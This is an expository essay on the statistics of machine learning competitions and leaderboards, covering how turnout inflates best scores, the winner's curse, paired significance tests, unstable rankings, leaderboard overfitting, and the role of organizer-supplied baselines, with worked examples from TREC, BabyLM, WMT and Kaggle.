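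A single failed attempt is compatible with almost any success rate, since the formula gives an upper bound of 95 percent for n = 1. At CoNLL-2003, Hammerton's neural network barely beat the baseline at finding names, yet researchers later built strong systems of the same kind for the same data. The bound applies only to teams with similar skills and tools, so it may not hold as tools improve. A faulty answer key or scoring program would also make every team fail, so before calling a task unsolved, the organizers should at least check that a correct answer would have scored as correct.

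### How turnout raises the best score

The best score tends to rise with the number of entries, even if the entries are no better on average. If each team has probability F(x) of scoring below x, then n independent teams all score below x with probability F(x)^n. That probability shrinks as n grows, so the best score is more likely to reach x.

If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, the expected best score is as follows:

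| Teams | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 65.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 67.7 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 70.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 72.5 |

Suppose three teams enter a new task, thirty enter two years later, and the typical team doesn't improve. The best score will still probably rise from about 64 to about 70, and a chart of yearly best scores will look like steady progress. Conversely, a shrinking task can appear to stagnate while its systems get better. Even a doubling in turnout, like the DRAGUN track's growth at TREC from five groups in 2024 to ten in 2025, would by itself add almost two points to the best score under the assumptions in the table.

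The best of a few scores also varies a lot by chance. With three teams, its standard deviation is 3.7 points in this example, so the best scores from two editions with the same turnout and equally good teams would typically differ by about four points.

How much the expected best score rises with turnout depends on how the scores are distributed. If they spread evenly between 50 and 70, for example, the expected best is 65 with three teams and 69.4 with thirty. Turnout matters more when one team is far ahead of the rest. Among the eight outside groups in the tip-of-the-tongue track at TREC 2025, SRCB came first with 0.68 and the runner-up scored 0.41. If only three of those eight groups, chosen at random, had entered, the expected best would have been 0.48. SRCB would have been absent in five cases out of eight, and nobody would then have scored above 0.41.

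The same calculation can make two years more comparable. An analyst can draw random subsets of the larger year's teams, each with as many teams as competed in the smaller year, and average the subsets' best scores. Comparing medians also works, because turnout doesn't systematically raise the median, though an influx of beginners would lower it. Neither method corrects for a harder or easier test. Correcting for difficulty requires running the same systems on both years' questions, as Cornell did with SMART at TREC.

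Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, varies its medal thresholds with the number of teams. According to *MLE-bench* (2024), which applies Kaggle's medal rules to AI agents, this is done so that a medal reflects a similar achievement in every competition. But the lowest bracket runs from 0 to 99 teams, so the same rule applies whether four teams enter or ninety.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

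A system's score depends partly on its quality and partly on which items happen to be in the test. The top-scoring system probably had some luck with the items, and it can't expect the same luck on a new test, so its score will tend to fall. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value.

Møllersen and Holsbø distinguish the best observed score from the score the best system would be expected to get on new data. People often use the best observed score to estimate this expected score, but it is biased upwards. In one of their simulations, 1,000 independent systems all have a true accuracy of 90 percent. The top score averages 92.9 percent on a test of 1,000 items, 91.7 percent on 3,000 and 91.0 percent on 10,000.

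With only four such systems and 3,000 items, the average top score would be about 90.6 percent, so the winner's curse is weaker when few systems compete. A small test can easily cancel this advantage. Four systems tested on 100 items would have an average top score of about 93 percent, slightly more inflated than the average top score of 1,000 systems tested on 1,000 items.

Shrinkage is the standard correction. It pulls each score towards the average, and it pulls harder when more of the spread is due to luck:

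corrected score = average + B × (score − average)

B = 1 − (variance due to luck / observed variance of the scores)

Take four teams whose scores average 60 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a winner on 65. On a 500-item test, luck has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so B is 0.81 and the winner's corrected score is 64. On a 100-item test, luck has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, almost as large as the whole observed spread. B is then only 0.04, and the corrected score is 60.2. In that case the winner's lead is about what one would expect from four equally good systems. (This treats each system's luck as separate. In practice systems tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so less of the spread between them is luck.)

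The number of test items determines the variance due to luck fairly well, but four entries give only a very rough estimate of the spread of scores among teams in general. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. With an observed standard deviation of 5 points, the true one could be anywhere from 2.8 to 18.6. On the 500-item test, B could then be as low as 0.40 or as high as 0.99, so the winner's corrected score could be anywhere between 62 and 65. The average that the scores shrink towards is even less certain, at 60 plus or minus 8. With thirty entries, the interval for the standard deviation narrows to between 0.80 and 1.34 times the estimate.

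Shrinkage depends on its assumptions even when thousands of teams enter. Møllersen and Holsbø applied a version of it to a Kaggle competition on recognizing melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Entries were scored by AUC, the probability that a system gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random harmless lesion. The correction lowered the winner's score from 0.949 to 0.899, which almost two thirds of the entries had exceeded. Although the test had 7,687 images, only about 130 were melanomas, so luck could affect the scores substantially. But the correction is probably too large, because it treated the entries as independent when many shared training data and used similar models.

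In another Kaggle competition, on diseases of the cassava plant, the winner's accuracy was 0.913 and the runner-up's was 0.904, on about 15,000 images. The winner's lead is unlikely to be luck, and shrinking the score towards thousands of weaker entries would be a mistake. Luck with the test items also can't explain SRCB's lead in the tip-of-the-tongue track. With 622 descriptions, the standard deviation due to luck is at most 0.02, and even with only eight groups, the correction lowers SRCB's score by less than 0.01.

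### Comparing two systems on 500 items

A ranking consists of many comparisons between pairs of systems, so it is useful to work through one of them. Suppose that systems A and B answer the same 500 questions. A gets 395 right (79 percent) and B gets 380 (76 percent), and their answers overlap like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 350 | 45 |
| A wrong | 30 | 75 |

The two systems do equally well on 425 of the questions. A's lead comes entirely from the other 75, of which A wins 45 and B wins 30. If the systems were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin flip. The standard error of the lead, which measures how much it would vary from one set of 500 questions to another, is

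√(45 + 30 − (45 − 30)² / 500) / 500 = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the lead is therefore 3 points plus or minus 3.4, or from −0.4 to 6.4. A is probably better, but the test narrowly fails to establish it.

This is a paired comparison, because it looks at how both systems did on each question. Treating the two percentages as results from separate tests would give a standard error of 2.6 points and a much wider interval, from −2.2 to 8.2. The paired comparison requires the systems' individual answers, which a table of scores doesn't include. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error. With the same lead and the same rate of disagreement, the interval would then run from 1.3 to 4.7, and A would be clearly better.

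Confirming a smaller lead takes a much bigger test. If the systems still disagreed on 15 percent of questions but A led by only one point, it would take about 4,100 questions to bring the chance that A isn't better down to 5 percent. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, reached a similar figure by simulation. They examined 347 papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. In the image classification papers, the typical lead over the next best method was one point and the typical test had 500 images, but establishing such a lead takes at least eight times as many. They estimated that 86 percent of the classification papers had more than a 5 percent chance of wrongly claiming to beat the runner-up. They didn't have the systems' individual answers, so they estimated from other datasets how often two systems are right on the same images.

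An earlier analysis, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), found that the runner-up's score lay within the winner's 95 percent confidence interval in 65 percent of 77 papers on outlining organs and tumours. That comparison doesn't pair the two methods' scores case by case, so some of those winners may well have been better.

### More test items and more systems

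The uncertainty in a ranking has two sources. The first is item noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. Adding questions reduces it and makes comparisons between the entered systems more precise. The second is that only a few of the systems teams could have built were entered. Only more entries reduce this uncertainty, because extra questions provide no information about systems that nobody entered.

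In VaxxStance 2021, a competition on detecting attitudes to vaccines in tweets, the team WordUp led the next team by about 0.07 in both Basque and Spanish, but only the Spanish lead was clear. Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante (2024), in *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions*, reanalysed this part of the competition, in which three teams submitted five runs. They used the bootstrap, which imitates the effect of choosing different test items. They drew 10,000 new test sets at random from the original tweets, with repeats allowed, and rescored every run on each one. With 312 Basque tweets, the 95 percent interval for the lead ran from −0.015 to 0.158, which includes zero, so the winner was uncertain. With 694 Spanish tweets, it ran from 0.021 to 0.115.

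The clearer Spanish result still compares only three teams. Suppose these three are a random sample of the teams that could have entered, and a fourth now joins. Each of the four is equally likely to have the best system, so the newcomer has a 1 in 4 chance of beating the others, whether the test has 312 tweets or 300,000. More generally, if n teams entered and k similar teams didn't, the chance that an absent team has the best system is k / (n + k). For four entrants and six absentees, that is 60 percent.

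Statistical analyses of leaderboards usually address only the first part of the uncertainty, and even then the result depends on what the analyst treats as the sample. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares every pair among 15 language models to calculate intervals for their ranks on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst possible rank is 15 minus the number significantly worse.

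One study used 100 questions from each subject and 100 wordings of the instructions, which gave 570,000 answers per model. When every answer was treated as a separate observation, the ranking looked certain, with only one possible rank for each model. The intervals overlapped when each subject was treated as one observation instead, and three different models could have been fourth. The first analysis applies only to this set of questions, whereas the second also allows for the subjects that a new test might include. By the same logic, a conclusion about systems in general needs a sample of systems, and a thinly attended task may provide only four.

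### Unstable rankings in biomedical competitions

*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of how stable competition rankings are. It covers all 150 biomedical image competitions the team could find up to 2016, which comprised 549 tasks. The median task had only 20 test cases.

To test the rankings, they asked the organizers of all 14 segmentation competitions held in 2015 for results on each test case, and 13 supplied them. Segmentation means outlining something in an image, such as a tumour in a scan. Of the 124 tasks in these competitions, they excluded 42 because fewer than three algorithms had entered, 25 because there was only one test case, and one because the measures didn't suit it. The remaining 56 tasks had an average of about 8.5 algorithms each. Most of the evidence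 therefore comes from tasks with few entrants, but not from those with fewer than three, which made up a third of the original tasks.

They ranked the algorithms by three measures. The Dice coefficient measures how much the algorithm's outline overlaps with the correct one. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the two outlines. The third measure is a variant of the Hausdorff distance that ignores the largest 5 percent of distances. For each task they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test cases and recalculated the ranking. The original winner kept first place in only 21 percent of tasks with the Dice coefficient, 11 percent with the Hausdorff distance and 9 percent with its variant.

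The typical ranking was less fragile than these figures suggest. In the median task, 15 percent of the losing teams came first in at least 1 percent of the Dice samples. With seven or eight losing teams per task, that is about one team, which may have come first in as few as 10 of the 1,000 samples. But some rankings were extremely fragile. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if a single test case had been left out.

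Rankings can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to the number of test cases. In one task, the algorithm that ranked last of ten by the ordinary Hausdorff distance ranked first by a variant of it. Several competitions ignored missing results when averaging, and a quarter of the 419 losing algorithms would have won if their teams had left out their worst cases.

The ranking could also depend on who drew the correct outlines. In 13 comparisons between annotators, switching from one to another changed the ranking twice for the Dice coefficient, six times for the Hausdorff distance and eight times for its variant. This evidence is weaker than the bootstrap results because ten of the 13 comparisons come from a single task with five annotators.

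#### When a small field has a stable ranking

Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, found similar instability in much larger competitions. They applied the bootstrap to 17 contests. One was the main track of a 2016 competition for SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The track had 29 solvers and 500 problems. The official winner came first in only 38 percent of the 10,000 bootstrap samples, and 16 different solvers came first at least once. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they could not separate the winner from 16 rivals, so they declared a 17-way tie. The tie means that 500 problems were too few to tell these solvers apart, though some may still be better than others.

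The same study includes a very stable ranking of four entries, from a 2015 track on locating objects from 1,000 categories in photographs. The track allowed extra training data. All four entries differed reliably from one another, and removing any one category left the ranking unchanged. The matching track without extra data had 62 entries. Removing a single category would have changed that ranking in 423 of the 1,000 cases, though never within the top ten.

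A ranking of four systems can be reliable for those four. Rankings with few entrants tend to look more stable because their scores are further apart. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, the expected gap between first and second place is 3.7 points with four teams and 2.1 with thirty. A winner may look secure because its closest rivals didn't enter, so a stable ranking of a few systems is poor evidence that the winner is among the best anyone could have built.

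### Fewer chances to overfit the test

Teams that can see their scores and resubmit may gradually fit their systems to the peculiarities of the test. This is called overfitting, and a competition with few submissions offers fewer chances for it. Overfitting differs from the winner's curse, which affects the top score even when every team submits only once and sees no scores until the end.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team could exploit an ordinary leaderboard without solving the problem. On a test with yes-or-no answers, the team submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that happen to score slightly above 50 percent, and combines them by majority vote. Because each set is right slightly more often than wrong on this test, the vote scores noticeably better. On new questions it would do no better than guessing. The false advantage grows roughly as √(k/n), where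 k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items.

The Ladder, a remedy for overfitting to leaderboard scores, publishes a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the team sees its previous best again and learns almost nothing. As a result, the leaderboard's maximum error grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

The √(k/n) rule, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test items, gives a rough estimate of how much a small field reduces the possible bias from such an attack. Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on data from a Kaggle photo-quality competition with 200 teams, 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 items behind its public leaderboard. If four teams had made five submissions each, the possible bias would have been about a ninth as large. But this advantage disappears if the test is also small, because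 20 submissions on 40 items have almost the same ratio of k to n as 1,785 submissions on 3,600 items.

The Ladder may not solve the problem for small tests either. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) identifies a weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so competitions with few entrants need less.

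Real competitors rarely behave like the attackers in these calculations. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits the test data into a public part, whose scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part that decides the final ranking. If teams had overfitted the public part, they should have scored lower on the private part.

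The public and private scores mostly agreed closely, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of overfitting among the top 10 percent of submissions, but the effect was usually less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions were competitions with very small test sets. For example, one had only 90 public items, and two others had private sets of 100 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

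Large competitions have exceptions too. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in simulated data, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth of nearly 2,000 participants in the final ranking, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

A top run can lose rank on held-out data without having overfit. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the top run on the public leaderboard for MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, had an expected rank of third or fourth on a set of held-out queries. The held-out set had only 45 queries, compared with 5,793 in the public set, so chance variation in which queries were included could account for much of the drop.

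The Kaggle findings suggest that having few submissions does little to reduce overfitting on a large test. If thousands of submissions usually inflate scores by less than a point, receiving only twenty can't prevent much more inflation than that. The benefit could be larger on a small test, but item noise is also greatest there. Roelofs and colleagues excluded every competition with fewer than 1,000 submissions, so their study provides no direct evidence about thinly attended ones.

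A task with few teams can still receive many submissions, as TREC's NeuCLIR track did with 274 runs. Teams at TREC get their scores only after submitting, so they couldn't tune those runs to the test results. But on a leaderboard that shows scores immediately, one team could make hundreds of attempts and overfit a small test, even with no rivals.

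## Baselines and entries supplied by the organizers

Many results tables include systems that no outside team submitted. The organizers add them to give readers something to compare the entries with, and in a small task they can fill much of the table. What it means to beat one of these systems depends on why it is there. Organizers' systems have at least five roles:

| Role | What the organizers add | What an entry that beats it has shown |
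|---|---|---|
| Trivial floor | Random guesses, or a rule that ignores most of the input | It does something more useful than the rule |
| Known reference method | An established method, such as BM25 in search | It improves on that version of the method, on this test |
| Component | A system that teams may build on | The team's additions helped |
| Stand-in | A strong system whose makers didn't enter | It beats that system as the organizers ran it |
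| Competitor | The organizers' own attempt at the task | It beats a rival that may have had advantages |

The BM25 runs in TREC's tip-of-the-tongue track were reference methods, but some groups also used the organizers' baselines as components of their own systems. Beating a baseline is less impressive for a run that reorders the baseline's results than for a system built from scratch, because the run already has those results to work with.

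Even a baseline as simple as random guessing takes some care. BabyLM is a yearly shared task on training language models with about as much text as a child encounters. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of world knowledge in which a model chooses between two texts and guessing scores 50 percent. Many teams at first reported 60 to 70 percent, probably because the scoring software always picked the same option when a model rated both texts equally probable. When the organizers broke ties at random, most models scored between 50 and 60 percent. A program that rated every pair as a tie should have scored 50 percent, but the original software would have given it a different score, so the organizers would probably have noticed the problem if they had run one.

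### When every entry beats the baseline

Beating a baseline shows that a field has advanced only if the baseline represents what the field could already do, and a trivial baseline doesn't. All sixteen systems at CoNLL-2003 beat the English baseline of 59.61, by margins from half a point to 29 points, but this doesn't show whether any of them was better than the systems of a few years earlier.

When few teams enter, all of them can beat even a stronger baseline by chance. Suppose the baseline is typical of the systems that teams enter. With n entries, each of the n + 1 systems is equally likely to come last, so the chance that every entry beats the baseline is 1/(n + 1). That is 1 in 5 for four entries, and it takes nineteen entries to reduce it to 1 in 20.

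The organizers may also supply several baselines. If there are m of them, all independent and typical of the entries, the chance that every entry beats every baseline is n!m!/(n + m)!, and the chance that no entry beats the best baseline is m/(n + m):

| Entries | Baselines | Every entry beats every baseline | No entry beats the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 35 | 3 in 7 |
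| 10 | 1 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 286 | 3 in 13 |

If four teams' systems and three baselines are all equally good, there is a 43 percent chance that one of the baselines will rank first. Three versions of one method count as fewer than three baselines in this calculation, for the same reason that several runs from one team count as fewer than several entries.

Every entry can also beat the baseline because the teams put more work into their systems than the organizers put into theirs. Organizers may run a baseline once with default settings, while a team spends months tuning its entry. Teams also often know the baseline's score in advance, and a team that can't reach it may decide not to submit.

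A much better argument for progress needs only one entry. If the organizers run the best earlier system on the same test, tune it about as much as the entries were tuned, and one entry clearly beats it, then that entry improves on the earlier state of the art. This argument therefore depends more on the strength of the baseline than on turnout.

### Search research and its weak baselines

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected results that papers at two leading conferences had reported on TREC's test collections from 1998 to 2008. Dozens of experiments had found improvements, and many of the papers claimed statistical significance. Yet there was little evidence that ad hoc retrieval, the basic task of finding documents relevant to a new query, had improved during the decade. The papers had mostly measured improvement against weak baselines, which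 often scored below the median system originally entered at TREC.

*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a shorter companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, gives more detail on the survey, which covered 108 papers. On the collection from the seventh TREC, most scores published since 1998 were no higher than those of the upper half of the original runs. A paper's final score depended more on the strength of its baseline than on its publication date. Terrier, a freely available search engine, scored 0.248 in mean average precision, which measures how close to the top of its lists a system places the relevant documents. That beat all but four results published on this collection since Terrier's release in 2005.

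Across all the ad hoc collections, only three papers reported scores above the best automatic run from the original TREC. That run may be an unfair target, since the best score in a large pool may owe something to luck, but Armstrong and colleagues reply that only the original teams worked without hindsight. Later researchers could study the queries and the correct answers, and had up to a decade of new ideas to draw on.

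The survey did find progress on one task, topic distillation (finding good starting pages for a broad subject on the web), where scores kept improving after 2003. The flat results on other tasks are therefore less likely to have come from the survey's method.

#### Why the gains didn't accumulate

Each of these papers could have been right that its method beat its baseline, but improvements don't necessarily add up. Suppose a basic search engine misses documents that use different words from the query. One researcher adds related words to the query, another uses a model that recognizes similar meanings, and each gains 0.03 over the basic engine. If both methods find the same missing documents, adding the second to an engine that already has the first will produce no further gain.

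Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, looked at whether neural networks had changed the situation. They examined papers from 2005 onwards that used TREC's 2004 Robust track collection, and extracted average precision scores from 109 of them. They compared these scores with baselines that included the track's median run, at 0.258, and an untuned version of RM3, which expands a query with words from the documents a first search ranks highly.

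| | All 109 papers | The 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the TREC median | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below the TREC median | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below untuned RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |

Only six papers beat the best run from 2004, which scored 0.333. The highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009 and came from a non-neural method. The table somewhat overstates the failure because some of the papers were about speed or other matters, not record scores, but this doesn't excuse the weak baselines in papers that did claim better results.

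Yang and colleagues then tested directly whether neural models would still improve results when the baseline was strong. They tuned BM25 with RM3 and had five neural models reorder its results. In one of their two setups, the baseline scored 0.3033 and four of the models scored between 0.2995 and 0.3051. The fifth, DRMM, scored 0.3152 and was the only one to improve on the baseline significantly.

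DRMM's originally reported gain was 0.024, from 0.255 to 0.279. Over the stronger baseline, it gained 0.012 in one setup and 0.014 in the other, roughly half as much. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show exactly how much the weak baseline had contributed. The original 0.279 was also lower than the score of untuned RM3, which uses no neural network.

Each of the five systems calculated its final score as a weighted mix of the baseline's score and its neural model's score. A neural model that added nothing could in principle have received zero weight. Two of the five systems still ended slightly below the baseline, because the weights were chosen on one set of queries and the systems were evaluated on another.

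These results apply to the versions of the models in one software package, trained on fairly little data. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that a 2020 replication with more models and entirely separate software reached the same conclusion. Weak baselines had hidden a lack of progress, but the conclusion covered only the neural methods of the time and didn't show that neural networks couldn't improve search. The best system in Yang and colleagues' experiment scored 0.472 on another measure, NDCG@20, while a newer system they mention, built by MacAvaney and colleagues on a pretrained language model, scored 0.538.

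Both surveys could use the original TREC runs for comparison because the tracks were well attended. The 2004 Robust track had at least fourteen groups, so its median was a reasonable guide to what a competent team could do. The median of four teams is a much poorer guide, so a small task depends more on the reference systems its organizers choose to run.

### Baselines that nobody beat

A simple baseline can be hard to beat. In word sense disambiguation, the original subject of Senseval, the standard example is a rule that always chooses a word's most frequent sense, whatever the sentence. Many systems scored below this rule in the Senseval and SemEval tasks that covered all the main words of a text.

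The baseline that always chooses a word's most common sense does well because most words have one dominant sense. Suppose "bank" means a financial institution in 85 of 100 sentences and a riverbank in the other 15. The baseline gets 85 right. A system that correctly labels 90 percent of the financial sentences and half of the river ones gets only 84 right, even though it can recognize some riverbanks. If the organizers averaged accuracy over the two senses instead, the system would win by 70 percent to 50. Losing to this baseline doesn't show that a system has learned nothing about meaning.

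The rule is simple to apply, but somebody must first label a lot of text by hand to find out which sense is the most frequent. A system that uses no labelled text is therefore at a disadvantage against it.

#### The BabyLM multimodal track

In 2024 BabyLM added a multimodal track, in which teams trained models on images as well as text. The two text-only tracks drew 18 and 11 teams, but the multimodal track drew three, which submitted eight models. The organizers supplied two baselines based on existing designs, GIT and Flamingo. Hu and colleagues give these averages for each team's best model and the better baseline:

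| System | Text tests | Vision tests |
|---|---|---|
| GIT-1vd125 | 61.3 | 52.6 |
| Wake/Sleep | 61.3 | 38.6 |
| Flamingo-CL | 57.1 | 46.3 |
| Flamingo baseline | 65.2 | 54.5 |

No entry beat the baseline on either average, and the organizers named no winner. Some entries did beat the baseline on individual tests. Wake/Sleep scored 73.6 on a grammar test where the baseline scored 70.9, and GIT-1vd125 scored 57.8 on a test of matching images with easily confused captions, where the baseline scored 51.6.

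The baseline's text average should apparently be 64.5, the mean of its four printed scores. The averages for the best baselines in the other two tracks are also 0.8 too high. Correcting these averages doesn't change who beat whom, but a mistake in a baseline's score affects every comparison with that baseline.

Hu and colleagues say the result "speaks to the difficulty of multimodal learning in general". But with three teams and two baselines, a baseline would have a 40 percent chance of coming top even if all five were equally good. The organizers meant the baselines as a starting point rather than as strong competitors, so it is somewhat surprising that no team beat them. Still, three unsuccessful teams are weak evidence that the task is hard for everyone.

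The next year's results are better evidence on this point. The organizers released the same baselines again, and *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports a single multimodal submission, BitMar. It averaged 26.7 on the vision tests, compared with 49.3 and 49.7 for the two baselines. BitMar is listed as a workshop paper, so the competition itself may have had no multimodal entry.

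But Ganescu and colleagues did beat the baselines with multimodal models, in a paper that won an award at the same workshop. They also argued that the image data the organizers supplied, which another model had already processed, might limit how well anyone could do. A second paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* reports multimodal models that beat earlier BabyLM baselines. A reader who looked only at the competition's results wouldn't have known that the baselines could be beaten.

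The organizers abolished the separate multimodal track for 2026 because it had too few submissions and none had outperformed the baselines (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Teams may still train on images when they enter the text-only tracks, but those tracks test only language. The results can therefore show whether images help a model learn language, but not whether small models are getting better at understanding images.

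#### Last year's winner as the baseline

In the main text track, by contrast, the organizers' 2025 baseline was GPT-BERT, the system that had won both text tracks in 2024. It had averaged 75.7 in the 100-million-word track, against 64.8 for the best baseline that year. One of its two inventors, Lucas Charpentier, had since become an organizer and helped train the 2025 baselines.

No entry in the 2025 competition beat the GPT-BERT baselines in that track. The organizers gave one award for performance on language tasks and another for resembling human learners. The winners scored 58.4 and 20.4 respectively, while the best GPT-BERT scores were 63.0 and 26.5. In 2024 the organizers had withheld the multimodal prize because no entry beat the baselines, but in 2025 they named winners that hadn't beaten the baselines. "Winner" can therefore mean either the best outside entry or the best system in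 the table, and readers can't tell which from the title alone.

Charpentier and colleagues also print seven baseline scores for this track, next to the scores of only four other models. Six of the seven come from three versions of GPT-BERT, each tested in two ways. On the language tasks these six range from 57.8 to 63.0, so the winning entry, at 58.4, beats one of them and loses to five. The highest of six scores is partly luck, as a competition's top score is, so it would be fairer to compare entries with a version of the baseline that the organizers had picked in advance.

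When the baseline is last year's winner, retrained with its inventor's help, failing to beat it is much less disappointing than failing to beat a naive system, and beating it is good evidence of progress. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks scored 58.3, one point above the best GPT-BERT score. That one-point gain is better evidence that the field is advancing than a twenty-point gain over a trivial baseline would be.

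### Systems that nobody submitted

When the makers of an important system don't enter a shared task, the organizers can often test it anyway. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, did this on a large scale in its general translation task in 2024 and 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 of them, and the organizers collected translations from the other 24, which were large language models and popular online translation services.

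Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model and one of the systems the organizers added, was the best overall and won in 14 language pairs. Without it, readers might have taken the best submitted system for the best available one. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the strongest entry in the constrained category, which limits the training data teams may use, and was in that category's top group for ten language pairs. Comparisons within the category are more useful for judging methods than comparisons with Gemini, which are more useful for choosing a translation system.

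A stand-in isn't quite the entry its makers would have submitted. They might have written better instructions or trained the model further for translation, so a submitted system that narrowly beats the stand-in might not have beaten the best its makers could have submitted. If the stand-in wins anyway, as Gemini did, this objection doesn't apply. The organizers' choice of stand-ins can also favour some companies over others. Several of WMT's organizers work for companies that build translation systems, including Google, so it helps if they publish the rule they used to choose.

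Entries supplied by the organizers don't count towards turnout. The task had 36 submitted systems, and the 24 others are no evidence that more researchers were interested in it. If the organizers of a task with four teams added six commercial models, the top score would be a much better guide to what is possible, but the table of ten would show no more about the methods that research groups were trying.

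The organizers also had human translators produce reference translations and ranked these alongside the systems. The human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, so they were not a ceiling on system performance. Human references vary in quality, as baselines do, so a system that beats one has only been shown to beat those translators under those working conditions.

### Organizers who compete

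Organizers sometimes enter their own tasks, and in a small task their entry can be a large share of the total. The results of BlackboxNLP 2025, for instance, include one from the organizers. In *Sharing Is Caring*, Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) reviewed about 100 shared tasks held between 2014 and 2016 at SemEval, CoNLL, WMT and two other series to estimate how often organizers take part and how well they do. They used a convenience sample, meant to show general trends.

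To compare tasks of different sizes, they calculated a normalized rank:

normalized rank = (rank − 1) / (number of teams − 1)

The top team gets 0 and the bottom team gets 1. The averages were as follows:

| Type of team | Teams | Average normalized rank | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company involved | 732 | 0.52 | 12.1 |
| Some company involvement | 85 | 0.22 | 8.6 |
| Company only | 93 | 0.23 | 7.5 |
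| Organizers | 56 | 0.08 | 3.5 |

An average of 0.08 is remarkably good. In three-team tasks, organizers would average 0.08 if they came first 84 percent of the time and second the rest. Low participation alone can't explain this, though Nissim and colleagues suggest that it can. If the order is random, a team in a two-team task gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a team in a three-team task gets 0, 0.5 or 1. Both average 0.5. The same is true for any number of teams above one, because each position in the top half is balanced by an equally likely one in the bottom half.

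Small tasks make the average rank more variable. The variation is greatest in two-team tasks, where each rank has a standard deviation of 0.5. If all 56 teams were in such tasks and were independent, the average would have a standard error of 0.07, and 0.08 would be more than six standard errors below 0.5. Chance is therefore a poor explanation unless the 56 teams are far from independent.

Nissim and colleagues say organizers took part in 5.8 percent of the shared tasks, but the percentage probably refers to teams. The four counts in the table add up to 966, and the 56 organizer teams are 5.8 percent of that. If the percentage referred to tasks, organizers would have taken part in about six out of 100. With an average of 3.5 participants each, six tasks would have only 21 teams in total. Fitting 56 organizer teams would require at least 16 such tasks, even if only organizers entered them.

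Even so, 56 entries is a lot. If organizers usually entered one team per task, they competed in about half of the sample. Perhaps the survey counted each language pair or subtask separately, so one group of organizers appears many times. If the 56 entries came from only six independent groups, the standard error could be as high as 0.2, and an average of 0.08 would be only about two standard errors better than chance.

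Sole entrants might also have pulled the average down. The formula gives 0/0 for a task with one team, and whoever compiled the data could reasonably have recorded that team as first, with a rank of 0. But this can't easily explain the whole effect. If organizers performed at an average level whenever they had rivals, 47 of the 56 would have to be sole entrants. The other nine would need to come from tasks with about 17 teams each to bring the average number of participants up to 3.5, which doesn't fit well with the survey's description of small, specialized tasks.

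So organizers probably did outperform their rivals. One possible reason is that they know the data early. They have seen how the labellers handled difficult cases, and they may have been developing a system for months before the training data came out. Another is that people who organize a task on an obscure problem are often the leading specialists in it, and they may be competing against newcomers. They could also quietly decide not to publish a disappointing result of their own.

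Early access to the data doesn't seem necessary for a good average. Teams with company members averaged 0.22 or 0.23, and most of them presumably saw the data when everyone else did. Skill and resources were enough to put them well ahead. Organizers did even better, but they faced fewer rivals, and the survey doesn't show how strong those rivals were. It would help to know how the organizers' systems performed on tests built by others.

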